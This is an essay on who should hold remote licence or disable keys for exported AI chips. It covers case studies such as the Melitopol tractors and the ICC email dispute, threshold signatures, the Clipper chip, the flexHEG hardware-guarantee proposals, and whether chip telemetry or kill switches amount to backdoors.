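In September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft made this decision itself, and Smith announced it 50 days after The Guardian published allegations about an Israeli military unit. He presented it as an ordinary business decision about what to offer customers. Many people would consider it Microsoft's right to withdraw its own services, but a chip maker with the only renewal key could claim the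 same freedom over machines it had already sold.

### The tractors from Melitopol

The best-known case of remote disabling involves farm machinery. In 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and shipped some of the equipment more than 700 miles to Chechnya. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the thieves found there that someone had locked it remotely. The trade magazine Farm Equipment reported that the troops took 27 machines worth almost $5 million and that GPS on the machines had shown where they were taken.

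The evidence is thin, because CNN's source was a Ukrainian businessman and later accounts, including one by the German broadcaster DW, relied on CNN. The accounts also differ on who locked the machines. Farm Equipment credits the dealer, Agrotek. The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* notes that the reports don't identify who did it, but adds that John Deere can control various functions of its machines wirelessly.

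If the story is right, a remote lock can stop a thief from using expensive equipment far from where it was stolen. The story is much weaker evidence on whether a maker should have the key. Either Agrotek, the dealer that had lost the machines, locked them itself, or John Deere did so, almost certainly in line with its dealer's wishes. Either way, nobody had to weigh a paying customer's claim that the machines were lawfully his.

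Chip smuggling usually involves a customer who has an invoice, denies having broken any export rule, and may be placing further orders. A chip maker might be much slower to disable that customer's GPUs than a tractor maker would be to lock a stolen tractor.

### The owner or operator

The data centre operator, which may or may not own the chips in its building, has the most direct knowledge of how they are used. It knows which customer is using which machine, so it can cut off one customer without affecting the others. It loses money when chips are stopped by mistake, and it already answers to its customers under contract and to the local courts. Ansari notes that cloud providers commonly suspend accounts and restrict customers' access to AI chips, which requires no new hardware.

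The operator may itself be the smuggler, like the front companies in Grunewald and Fist's model, in which case it would renew its own licences. Even an honest operator has some incentive not to cut off a suspicious customer, because it would lose the rent. The threat of losing access to future chips would give established cloud companies a reason to act anyway, but it would do little to deter a shell company that expects to exist for a year.

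Contracts and local courts have limits too. Ansari points out that a customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and that cloud providers can't control chips on a customer's own premises.

An owner-held key works well against theft. If someone steals a GPU, the owner can stop renewing its licence without involving a government. Some buyers might pay for this protection. But an owner-held key doesn't enforce export controls, because those exist partly to restrain owners.

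### The exporting government

The argument for the exporting government has three premises:

1. It sets the terms on which a chip leaves the country, so it should be able to enforce them after delivery.
2. It can combine location evidence with customs records and intelligence that no company has.
3. Its officials act under statute and have to account for their decisions.

Disabling a chip to enforce export terms affects people besides the buyer who agreed to them, such as a research group that rents time on the chip. The usual reply is that exported goods often carry conditions on resale and use, and that an operator can warn its customers about them. This reply seems fair for future sales but is weaker for H100s already in data centres, whose owners bought them without any such condition.

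Intelligence helps a government find smugglers, but accused owners will find it hard to contest evidence they haven't seen, such as an intercepted message. A government could let an independent reviewer with a security clearance examine the evidence, though this would cause some delay and put its sources at some risk.

The case for the government as sole key holder is weakest on accountability. Officials in Washington answer to Congress and American courts, but foreign chip owners can't vote for Congress and currently have limited access to the courts. Congress could give them a right of review, but without one they would have to trust the government to restrain itself.

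Many foreign buyers might not accept a single key holder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Heim's observation that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using the chips, and concludes that no single government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because concentrated authority creates a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would reject. He rates the idea as politically speculative.

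CNAS's December 2024 working paper supports offline licensing but states that it does not imply "an at-will remote shutdown capability", which the paper does not advocate. This is technically correct, because a refusal takes effect only when the current licence expires. But unless a rule limits the reasons for refusal, the key holder can still shut a chip down at will by refusing the next licence, with a delay of a few days or weeks.

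*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a paper on the FlexHEG design, distinguishes chips that enforce a general rule, such as a cap on the size of training runs, from chips that need a licence for ordinary use. A general rule applies to every owner, so whoever sets it can't easily single one out. If a chip needs a licence, the issuer can in effect switch it off remotely. A government that wanted to reassure its allies could rely on general rules wherever possible, but they don't suit anti-smuggling enforcement, which aims to stop particular chips in particular hands.

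### The prosecutor's email account

A dispute over an email account in The Hague shows that the worry about foreign control has a practical basis. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email. Microsoft disputes this. According to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, Smith told reporters that the company's measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC".

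Microsoft (2025) gave a fuller account to Danish media, saying that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and that it had never stopped or suspended services to the ICC. It did not specify who disconnected Khan. The court could have done it, or Microsoft could have cut him off while continuing to serve the organisation.

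Other accounts don't settle the matter. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays a claim that the court moved Khan's email to Proton, a Swiss service. According to a summary of a New York Times article by Satariano and Smialek (2025), Microsoft suspended the account and said it made the decision in consultation with the court. Microsoft also told a UK parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction, but maintained that the court made the decisions about user access.

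All these versions agree that an official in the Netherlands lost access to an American company's service after an American sanctions order. The order worked through the supplier if Microsoft disconnected him, or through the customer if the court did, perhaps to keep the rest of its services. The US government needed no key of its own in either case, so giving the key to an American maker would do little to reassure a foreign buyer.

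The comparison with chips is imperfect. Email is a continuing service, and a customer can switch providers, while a GPU is a purchased machine that today keeps working whatever its maker's relations with the buyer. Requiring an operating licence would make the GPU more like the email account. It would also be less targeted than sanctions on a named person, because each of Petrie's licences applies to a chip that many people may be using.

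### The host government

The government of the country where the chip is located has the simplest claim to authority, because its laws already apply to the building that houses the chip. The country's police can enter the building, its courts can hear both sides, and most of the people who would suffer from a mistaken shutdown are its residents.

An exporting government will object that the host may not want to enforce another country's export controls. Data centres bring investment, and a host that sees the controls as America's problem could keep renewing licences for chips it suspects are on their way to China. The exporter can then restrict future sales to that country. This could work on a government that wants many more chips, but it punishes honest buyers there along with the smugglers.

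If a government holds the key, the courts are a safeguard only where they are independent. A government could use the key against a newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign company it wanted to pressure. O'Gara and colleagues accept that governments might misuse hardware mechanisms for control, but find it unclear how much this would add to governments' existing digital surveillance.

A host government needs the key less than anyone else, because it can seize the servers, cut off the electricity or order the operator to stop. It can also influence chip purchases. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that the authorities had summoned ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain their reliance on Nvidia's H20 chips, while media linked to the cyberspace regulator recommended keeping the chips out of government systems.

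A remote key is most useful to a party that can't send anyone to the building where the chips are, usually the exporting government. If the host country held the only key, nobody abroad could switch off the chips its hospitals or banks use by refusing a licence.

### Limits that could bind a holder

Any of the four possible key holders would be less worrying if the law limited what it could do with the key. The licensing proposals include a fair amount of detail on when to withhold a licence, but very little on the rights of the person who loses one.

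| Question | CNAS, January 2024 summary | Petrie | CNAS, December 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Manufacturer or regulator | Left open, but probably not the manufacturer | Could require several governments and companies |
| On what grounds? | Breach of export terms or refusal of a required check, as examples | No regulatory approval, missing chips, or an emergency | Smuggling or breach of an international agreement, as examples |
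| With what notice? | Blank | Blank | Should be predictable for the user; no period given |
| Who reviews a refusal? | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Who pays for a mistake? | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Who takes over the key? | Blank | Blank | Blank |

These papers were meant to show that licensing was feasible and worth funding, and none is presented as a draft statute. The gaps still matter because a foreign buyer would want them filled before accepting the hardware.

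A statute could list the grounds on which the key holder may act, such as theft, diversion and refusal of a required check, and rule out everything else, including pressure in a trade dispute. Some proposals would allow much wider grounds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let a central authority deny renewals according to "current risk levels", and Petrie would let regulators delay licences broadly if any AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. An owner who had done nothing wrong could then lose the use of its chips because another company's system showed such capabilities. This power may be justified, but it is an emergency measure and should have its own rules.

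Warning a suspected smuggler normally gives him time to act. Expiring licences reduce this problem because the chip stops on the same day whether or not the owner is warned. If the key holder issued 30-day licences and told the owner as soon as it decided to refuse the next renewal, the owner would have 15 days' notice on average. A smuggler would gain no computing time, though he might use those days to hide or sell the chips. With a command that stops the chip immediately, any advance notice would give him extra computing time.

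**Review.** A six-month appeal is little use to an owner whose chips stop next week, but letting the chips run in the meantime would reward smugglers for appealing. A compromise would be to issue seven-day licences while a court or tribunal considered the case, so that each extra week of use required a new decision. The reviewer would also need reliable records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes tamper-evident logs of every licence and enforcement action, open to independent audit, which would probably have shown who disconnected Khan.

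The cost of mistakenly stopping a customer's chips depends on the customer. If 64 GPUs stopped for a week and equivalent ones rented for $2 an hour each, renting replacements would cost about $21,500 (64 × 168 × 2), which Nvidia or a government could easily afford. A customer that couldn't move its data or find spare GPUs at short notice might lose far more. Making the key holder pay the full loss would encourage care, but it would also make a maker even more reluctant to refuse anyone. A government might reasonably pay for mistakes made on its orders, even when the maker carried them out.

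If a maker with the only key went bankrupt and its licence server closed, every chip on a 30-day licence would stop permanently within a month. The law could require the maker to deposit a copy of the key with a trustee, or to keep ready a signed firmware release that removed the licence check, but thieves could then steal the copy or the release. If another company bought the maker, the key would pass to the new owner, possibly in a different country, unless the law required approval for the transfer.

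Governments change too. CNAS recommended an executive order to start the work, but a president can revoke an executive order as easily as issue one. The 2023 order that required developers to report large training runs lasted less than 15 months, much shorter than the working life of a GPU. Limits on a government's use of a key would need to be in legislation, and preferably also in a treaty with the countries that buy the chips.

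### A hospital and a suspected smuggler

Suppose a data centre in an allied country contains 1,000 GPUs. A hospital uses 64 of them to read scans. A trading company has the other 936, and the exporting government suspects the company plans to ship them to China, as the smuggler in Malaysia did after the inspectors left. The government wants the chips disabled.

The answer depends first on who owns the GPUs. If the hospital and the trading company each own their servers, the key holder could refuse licences for the company's 936 chips and renew the hospital's 64, but only if it had a record linking each chip to its owner. In Petrie's scheme, the owner's name and the location are optional in a licence application, so a government that hadn't asked for them might know only that the building contained 1,000 licensed chips.

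If both customers rent from the operator, the same GPU might serve the hospital in the morning and the trading company at night. No chip licence could then separate the two customers. But a tenant doesn't own the GPUs and can't easily ship them anywhere, so the suspicion would have to be about the operator or about what the tenant was computing.

| Sole key holder | What it could do | To whom it would answer |
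|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Refuse renewals for the chips it can link to the suspect, or for the whole building | Its home government, its shareholders and its direct customers, who may not include the hospital |
| Operator | Cut off the suspect and keep the hospital running, or protect a paying customer | Both customers under contract, and the local courts |
| Exporting government | Refuse renewals on evidence that it keeps secret | Its own legislature and, to a limited extent, its own courts |
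| Host government | Refuse the suspect's renewals, or keep every chip running while the police investigate | The local courts and voters, including the hospital's patients |

The operator could act most precisely, and an honest one could cut off the suspect within the hour without any new mechanism. The host government could send police to secure the 936 GPUs, which would do more to prevent smuggling than a licence with three weeks left. So the exporting government should first ask for help, even if it holds the only key. The key becomes important when the operator is complicit and the host government won't act.

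In that situation, an exporting government without ownership records would have to choose between letting a probable smuggler continue and shutting down a hospital in a friendly country. A statute could settle the question in advance by forbidding the government to refuse a licence without evidence about that particular chip. Exempting whole buildings that contain a hospital would be a mistake, because smugglers would rent space in them. A rule that protects individual chips would keep the hospital's 64 GPUs running without protecting the other 936, provided that someone had recorded which GPUs were the hospital's when they were installed.

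## Splitting control among several key holders

Suppose five governments shared the power to renew the licences in that data centre, and each renewal needed signatures from three of them. If one government suspected the trading company, it could not stop the hospital's GPUs by itself, because the other four could still renew the licences. This protection depends on how many holders must agree and whether they decide independently.

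### Copies, vetoes and threshold signatures

The simplest way to share a key is to give every holder a full copy. Any holder can then act alone, even if the others object. With five holders, a thief can steal the key from any one of them, and no one can tell from a signature whose copy made it.

At the other extreme, every holder has a veto. Each has its own key, and the chip acts only on requests that all five have signed. A dishonest holder can't get a request approved alone, but any holder can block every request by refusing to sign or losing its key.

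A threshold signature is a middle option between these two. Each holder has a share of a single key, and a set number of holders, such as three of the five, must take part in signing. The chip receives one ordinary signature and checks it against one public key.

The usual method of making the shares works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to use it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, draws the line y = 7 + 3x, and gives the holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can work out the line and find the secret at x = 0. A single holder learns nothing about the secret, because a line through one point could have any height at x = 0. If three holders must agree, the line is replaced by a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems apply the same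 principle to very large numbers, using remainders after division by a large prime.

If the holders pooled their shares to recover the key, whoever did the arithmetic would then have all of it. Threshold signatures avoid this. In one family of schemes, a signature is a number H, computed from the message, raised to the power of the secret key, so here it would be H<sup>7</sup>. The first holder computes H<sup>10</sup> and the second H<sup>13</sup>. Since 7 = 2 × 10 − 13, anyone can combine the two results:

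(H<sup>10</sup>)<sup>2</sup> ÷ H<sup>13</sup> = H<sup>7</sup>.

The two holders produce a valid signature without either revealing its share. They can also create the shares jointly, so that nobody ever has the whole key. Outsiders then don't need to trust a claim that somebody destroyed the original key, as they must with Nvidia's device keys.

FlexHEG, the design that adds a separate guarantee processor to each AI chip, gets the same effect by counting signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a chip that stores a list of authorised signers. When new firmware arrives, the chip counts each listed signer only once and accepts the firmware if the count reaches the required number. Separate signatures show who approved a change, which a single threshold signature generally doesn't. But replacing a signer means changing the list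 on every chip, whereas the holders of a threshold key can issue new shares without changing the chips.

Either method has to cover the firmware as well as the licences, because whoever signs the firmware can remove the licence check.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose there are five holders. Each has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that it would sign something it shouldn't, and a 10% chance of being unwilling or unavailable when a legitimate request comes. Assume for now that the holders are independent of each other. If k signatures are required, the chance of misuse is the chance that at least k holders are compromised:

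M(k) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.05<sup>i</sup> × 0.95<sup>5−i</sup>, summed from i = k to 5,

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from five. The chance that a legitimate action is blocked is the chance that fewer than k holders will sign, which uses the same formula with 10% in place of 5% and a sum from i = 6 − k to 5.

| Signatures required | Misuse possible | Legitimate action blocked |
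|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The first row is equivalent to giving each holder a full copy, and the last to giving each holder a veto. Requiring three signatures instead of one makes misuse almost 200 times less likely, and legitimate actions still succeed more than 99% of the time. A fourth signature reduces the chance of misuse by another 0.11 percentage points but raises the chance of a blocked action by 7.3 points. On these numbers, three signatures is the best choice if misuse would do between about 0.4 and 65 times as much harm as a blocked action. A fourth is worthwhile only above that range.

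The table describes actions that need a signature, such as installing a new rule, but with operating licences the harmful act may be a refusal to sign. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a licence signed by any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. A chip would then stop only if all of those states refused to sign, which protects an owner who has fallen out with one of them. But a smuggler would need only one compromised state, and with five states the chance of finding one is 22.6%. If all five had to sign, any one of them could shut down any chip. If any three of the five signatures were enough, it would take three states to keep a chip running and three to stop it.

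### When the holders are not independent

The low figures in the middle of the table depend heavily on the holders acting independently. Suppose three of the five holders are companies in one country, and its government can order all three to sign or refuse. If there is a 5% chance that it improperly orders them to sign, the chance of misuse under a three-of-five rule is 5% rather than 0.12%. If there is a 10% chance that it orders them to refuse, the chance of blocking is 10% rather than 0.86%, because the other two holders can't reach three signatures on their own.

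Allied governments are more separate than that, though they share intelligence and may depend on the same larger ally for chips or defence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something affects all five at once, such as a false intelligence report that persuades them all to sign. Even if they are otherwise independent, the chance of misuse under a three-of-five rule rises to about 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures lowers it only to 1.0%, because a higher threshold doesn't prevent a mistake that all the holders make together. Similarly, if holders use the same signing software, one flaw could expose all their keys.

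Choosing rivals as key holders would make joint misuse less likely, but rivals would probably refuse each other's requests more than 10% of the time, so more legitimate actions would fail.

### The Clipper chip

The US government tried splitting a key in 1993, when it introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones developed by the National Security Agency. Each chip had its own key, which the government could use to decode calls. The government split this key into two components. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, kept one, and an office of the Treasury Department kept the other. Decoding a call required both components, so both agencies had to take part.

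An agency that wanted to listen to a call first needed legal authority for the wiretap, normally a court order. The chip sent a data field with each call to identify itself. The agency then certified its authority to both custodians. Each custodian released its component, and the agency combined the two to decode the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw in the design. The receiving chip checked the data field before it would decode a call, but the check was too short, so a user could find a false field that passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the custodians' key components could no longer decode it.

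The Justice Department was the only significant buyer of phones with the chip, and the project was dead by 1996.

Splitting the key meant that a corrupt official or a burglar at one agency could not have decoded anything. If each agency independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be 0.25%. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch and answered to the same president, so splitting the key did not reduce the risk of an improper order from above. A judge normally had to approve the wiretap but didn't hold a component, so the cryptography would not have stopped the two agencies from skipping that step. Giving a court one of the components would have been a better safeguard, at least for Americans.

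Many of the chip's critics objected to the government having this access at all, so adding a second custodian inside the government did not address their objection. Foreign buyers had even less reason to care which American department held which component.

Clipper's commercial failure suggests that a foreign buyer of AI chips would want at least one key holder outside the US government's control. It doesn't prove that buyers will reject every split key, because Clipper is only one case and had other problems. Its cipher was secret, so outside experts couldn't test it, and people who wanted encryption could get it elsewhere without giving the government a key.

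### The flexHEG proposal

FlexHEG would spread the keys across countries. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original idea, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the three-part 2025 report. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed an earlier version in August 2024, in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Its chips would accept a new rule only if a set number of authorised parties had signed it. The rules might limit the size of training runs or require safety tests during training.

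The whole design would be open source, although someone would still have to check that the finished hardware matched it. Chip owners could compile firmware updates themselves from the published code. The chip would enforce the rules on its own and would never report to anyone without the owner's permission. It could work in a data centre with no outside connection.

By 2025 the plan had become more modest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of the later report, concludes that key parts of the original vision are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip can't determine whether someone is looking for software flaws to fix them or to exploit them, so authorities would need some information from outside the chip. Nobody could justify complete trust in a new tamper-proof enclosure either, so chips would need occasional inspections, which require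 a register of each chip's owner and location. The 2025 report therefore gives much more attention to hardware that could verify claims but not block anything.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a small set of "approvers" must all sign every rule change. Each approver would be a major state or a group of states, such as several smaller ones acting together. The manufacturer would put the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. Because every approver has a veto, the one least worried about AI risks effectively decides how strict the rules can be.

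The alternative is to require k of n votes for a change, and larger states might have more votes. To block a change alone, a state needs n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) If a change needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it, because holding only three would leave the other states with enough votes to pass it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would bring the system close to the approver model.

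Petrie and Aarne would also allow different thresholds for different changes. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need a smaller one. An update could change who signs future updates, so whoever can meet the highest threshold can rewrite the rest. The founding agreement would have to set the threshold for changing the signers at least as high as the threshold for any power it was meant to protect.

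A state without a veto could be bound by a rule aimed at it, such as one that slowed a type of chip used mainly there. To limit the damage, Aarne and Petrie discuss a "baseline ruleset", a permanent set of rules that a state's chips could fall back to if it didn't accept new ones. The baseline would always allow small clusters and certain approved work, such as running a model that authorities had already judged safe. They compare this to a bill of rights. A hospital could probably keep reading scans under such rules, but a country couldn't develop leading AI models, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept that limit indefinitely.

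The baseline would also be hard to build. It offers protection because nobody can take it away, but that also means nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction if it contained a mistake.

The original vision also included a more ambitious safeguard, rules that would limit what future rules could contain. For instance, chips might reject any update that made them report to an authority. This would require a formal language precise enough to define "reporting" and a permanent layer of firmware that enforced the definition without errors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers this most likely infeasible for early versions, and doubts that those with the power to set rules would restrict themselves in this way.

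Under a simpler "ratchet" design, owners could decline any update, so they would accept only those that gave them more freedom. This would protect minorities well, but the first version of the rules would have to be very strict, because nobody could tighten them later.

Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies plan to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI development may continue on the same hardware after that.

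By their own estimates, the target looks optimistic for mechanisms built into new chips. They estimate that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the process would finish between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding parts to existing machines would be faster. Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network card, through which a chip exchanges data with other servers, so that it also serves as the guarantee processor.

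The prototypes so far have been modest. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures power use. A version that rival states would trust is very unlikely to be in large-scale use in 2027.

### Deadlock in an emergency

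Shared control is slow, which is a problem when a decision is urgent. Suppose researchers discover a flaw that lets chip owners evade the rules, and every key holder must sign the fix. A key holder that was already exploiting the flaw could refuse to sign, leaving the others bound by rules it was ignoring.

FlexHEG updates would expire after perhaps three months, so that owners couldn't avoid new rules by keeping old firmware. If the approvers failed to agree on the next update in time, every chip would lock down or fall back to the baseline. This deadline makes refusal more powerful, because an approver could use it to extract concessions.

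Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the current rules. If one signature were enough, no single state could block an extension to force concessions from the others. But a state could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder but lets a smaller group block an extension. With three approvers, for example, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

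One proposal is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the processor couldn't issue two conflicting updates for the same period. The details are still a research question.

Extensions prevent a sudden shutdown but don't help to pass an urgent new restriction. A treaty could let three of five approvers impose one for 30 days, after which it would lapse unless all five confirmed it. Three approvers could keep declaring emergencies, so the treaty would also have to limit how often they could do so.

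Some people might welcome a deadlock. Aarne and Petrie consider the argument that AI development affects everyone and should go ahead only if all the major parties consent. They think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research and development, while chips running existing services stayed on the baseline. A dispute between governments could then halt a training run without interrupting the AI services a hospital uses.

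### Collusion and defection

A threshold does not protect against a group of key holders large enough to meet it. Under a three-of-five rule, three governments acting together can do anything that one government could do if it held the only key. Giving each likely victim a veto would prevent this but cause more deadlock. If each government signed separately, the signatures would at least identify the three, provided that the agreement required them to publish what they signed.

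A member might also cheat alone. Aarne and Petrie model this as a choice between two rival powers that can either keep an agreement or break it and race to develop AI. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. Keeping the agreement is better if

W × (1 − c) × p < 1,

where W is the value of winning, c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins, provided there is no catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, then W × (1 − c) is 1.35, and cheating pays only if p is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, cheating pays once p is above 56%, which is barely better than even odds. The model can't say whether a real agreement would last, because nobody knows these values, but it does show how much depends on how far ahead a cheater could get.

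Shared control over binding rules could increase that lead. A state that had secretly escaped the rules could use its veto to keep its rivals bound by them. Under an agreement that only verified each side's actions, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the cheating, because nothing in their own chips would stop them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification agreement would probably be more stable, even though it is easier to leave. The exception would be if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which they don't find particularly plausible at present.

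### Hardware made by a rival

A government with a share of the signing key may still suspect that the chip contains a backdoor. A rival's factory that puts the list of signers into the chip could add a name or build a processor that ignores the list. The governments could examine an existing design together or jointly develop a new one, explaining each choice to one another. Aarne and Petrie think joint development matters most for the tamper-proof enclosure, because physical defences are harder to verify than software.

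Where trust is too low for that, two blocs could each make a security processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If one bloc hid a function in its processor to escape the rules, that function would fail unless the other bloc had built in the same one. Other countries could rely on the device as long as they believed the two blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest, only as an illustration, that duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

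The part that compares the two processors' outputs would still need a protective enclosure that both sides trusted. One bloc's enclosure could be placed inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since each would want to build something the other couldn't open.

Two processors that must agree work like a two-of-two signature. Neither bloc could secretly permit something that the other's processor blocked, but either could stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. This arrangement would protect both sides against cheating much better than against sabotage. A country worried mainly about a foreign shutdown would be safer with chips that could verify its claims but had no shutdown mechanism.

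## When a control counts as a backdoor

Nobody can remotely shut down a chip that only reports its location. Yet in July 2025 China's internet regulator treated American plans for location reporting as grounds to suspect a backdoor in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had one, then used the same word to criticize American proposals for remote off-switches. Supporters of location checks replied that the checks are not backdoors. The dispute is partly about facts and partly the result of people using "backdoor" in different senses.

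### The terms

Telemetry is operating data, such as temperature, power use or location, that a machine sends to whoever monitors it. A geofence changes what a device will do depending on where it is, for example by slowing a GPU that leaves Malaysia. A kill switch disables a chip by remote command. Geofences and kill switches change what the owner's chip can do, while telemetry only provides information to someone who then has to act by other means.

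"Backdoor" is harder to define. In *China Pressures Nvidia Over Serious Security Issues in H20 Chip, Demands Explanation*, the Asia Business Daily explains it as a path that bypasses security or authentication. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the policy arm of an American nonprofit, supports compulsory location checks and defines a backdoor in *The Chip Security Act* as "hidden, undocumented system access". Nvidia does not define the term in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, but contrasts backdoors with optional software that the user controls, and calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

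These definitions differ on whether a control that everyone knows about and nobody can refuse is a backdoor. The US government announced the Clipper chip's wiretap access openly, yet the Action Fund itself calls that access a backdoor, so secrecy can't be the only test. But counting everything beyond the user's control would be too broad, because it would include the signature check that stops an H100 from running altered firmware. An owner can't remove that check, but it gives nobody access to the machine.

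A more workable definition is a means of access or control that the owner either doesn't know about or can't refuse.

### Five features to check

**Disclosure** comes first because an owner can't agree to a function, or turn it down, without knowing that it exists.

**Consent** means the owner agreed to the function, by installing it or by signing a contract that described it. Agreement at the time of sale doesn't cover a second-hand buyer who never saw the contract, or an update that adds something the first buyer never agreed to.

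**Ability to refuse** is a matter of degree. An owner who refuses might face no consequences, lose the warranty, lose the chance to buy more chips, face a fine, or find that the chip has stopped working.

**Limited function** means that the mechanism can do only what its maker has disclosed. Software that can read and send out a GPU's data is less dangerous than software that can also change the GPU's settings.

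**Openness to inspection** lets an outsider check the maker's claims about the function. Published source code helps if the outsider can also confirm that the machine is running it.

Whether a mechanism is a backdoor depends largely on whether it is disclosed and whether the chip's owner can refuse it. Limiting what a mechanism can do reduces the harm it can cause, but a hidden function that only reported a chip's location would still be a backdoor. Inspection matters because owners otherwise have to rely on the maker's claims about what the mechanism does.

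| Mechanism | Does the owner know? | Did the owner agree? | Can the owner refuse? | What can it do? | Can outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-installed location agent | Yes | Yes, by installing it | Yes, by removing it | Read and send data | Yes, if the code is public, but not what happens on the server |
| Mandatory location report | Yes | Under pressure | Only at a cost | Read and send data | As above |
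| Expiring licence | Yes, if announced | At the sale, for new chips | Not without losing the use of the chip | Stop the chip | Depends on the design |
| Undisclosed disable command | No | No | No | Stop the chip | Only if somebody finds it |

Nvidia sells one such customer-installed agent, called Fleet Intelligence. Before its release, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported that it would be an optional update built on confidential computing and would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the agent is open source, can only read data, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. It works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though only the two newer generations get cryptographic attestation. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控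 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes it as neither a built-in GPS locator nor a remote off-switch.

This would be hard to call a backdoor. A cautious customer might still worry about the data, because open-source code shows what the agent sends but not what Nvidia does with it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that certain neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US would have to use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software may be the same as before, but refusing it now has consequences. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how serious they are, because the company gave no start date and, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out, no penalty for failing to comply.

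The published descriptions don't suggest that a GPU would stop working if its operator removed the agent. The likely penalty is commercial, such as losing access to the next generation of chips, which a company that only rents out Nvidia GPUs could hardly risk. Such a company can fairly complain of coercion, but it knows that the agent is there, can read the code and can physically remove it, so "compulsory reporting" describes the arrangement better than "backdoor". That would change if Nvidia moved the function into firmware that owners could not decline, or began collecting other data without saying so.

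The expiring licence is the most difficult case. If the maker discloses it before the sale, nothing is hidden and the buyer can choose another supplier. The licence also involves no command, so it falls outside a strict definition of a kill switch, although an issuer can get the same result after a delay by refusing to renew. Buyers of H100s that Nvidia sold without such a condition never agreed to one. If an update imposed licences on those chips and their owners had no realistic way to decline it, the result would be a backdoor under the definition above, even if Nvidia had announced it publicly.

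The undisclosed disable command fails every test, even if its holder means to use it only on smuggled chips. But until somebody sends the command, a chip with such a command may behave just like a chip without one, so it is easy to claim that a chip has one and hard to disprove the claim.

### The H20 summons

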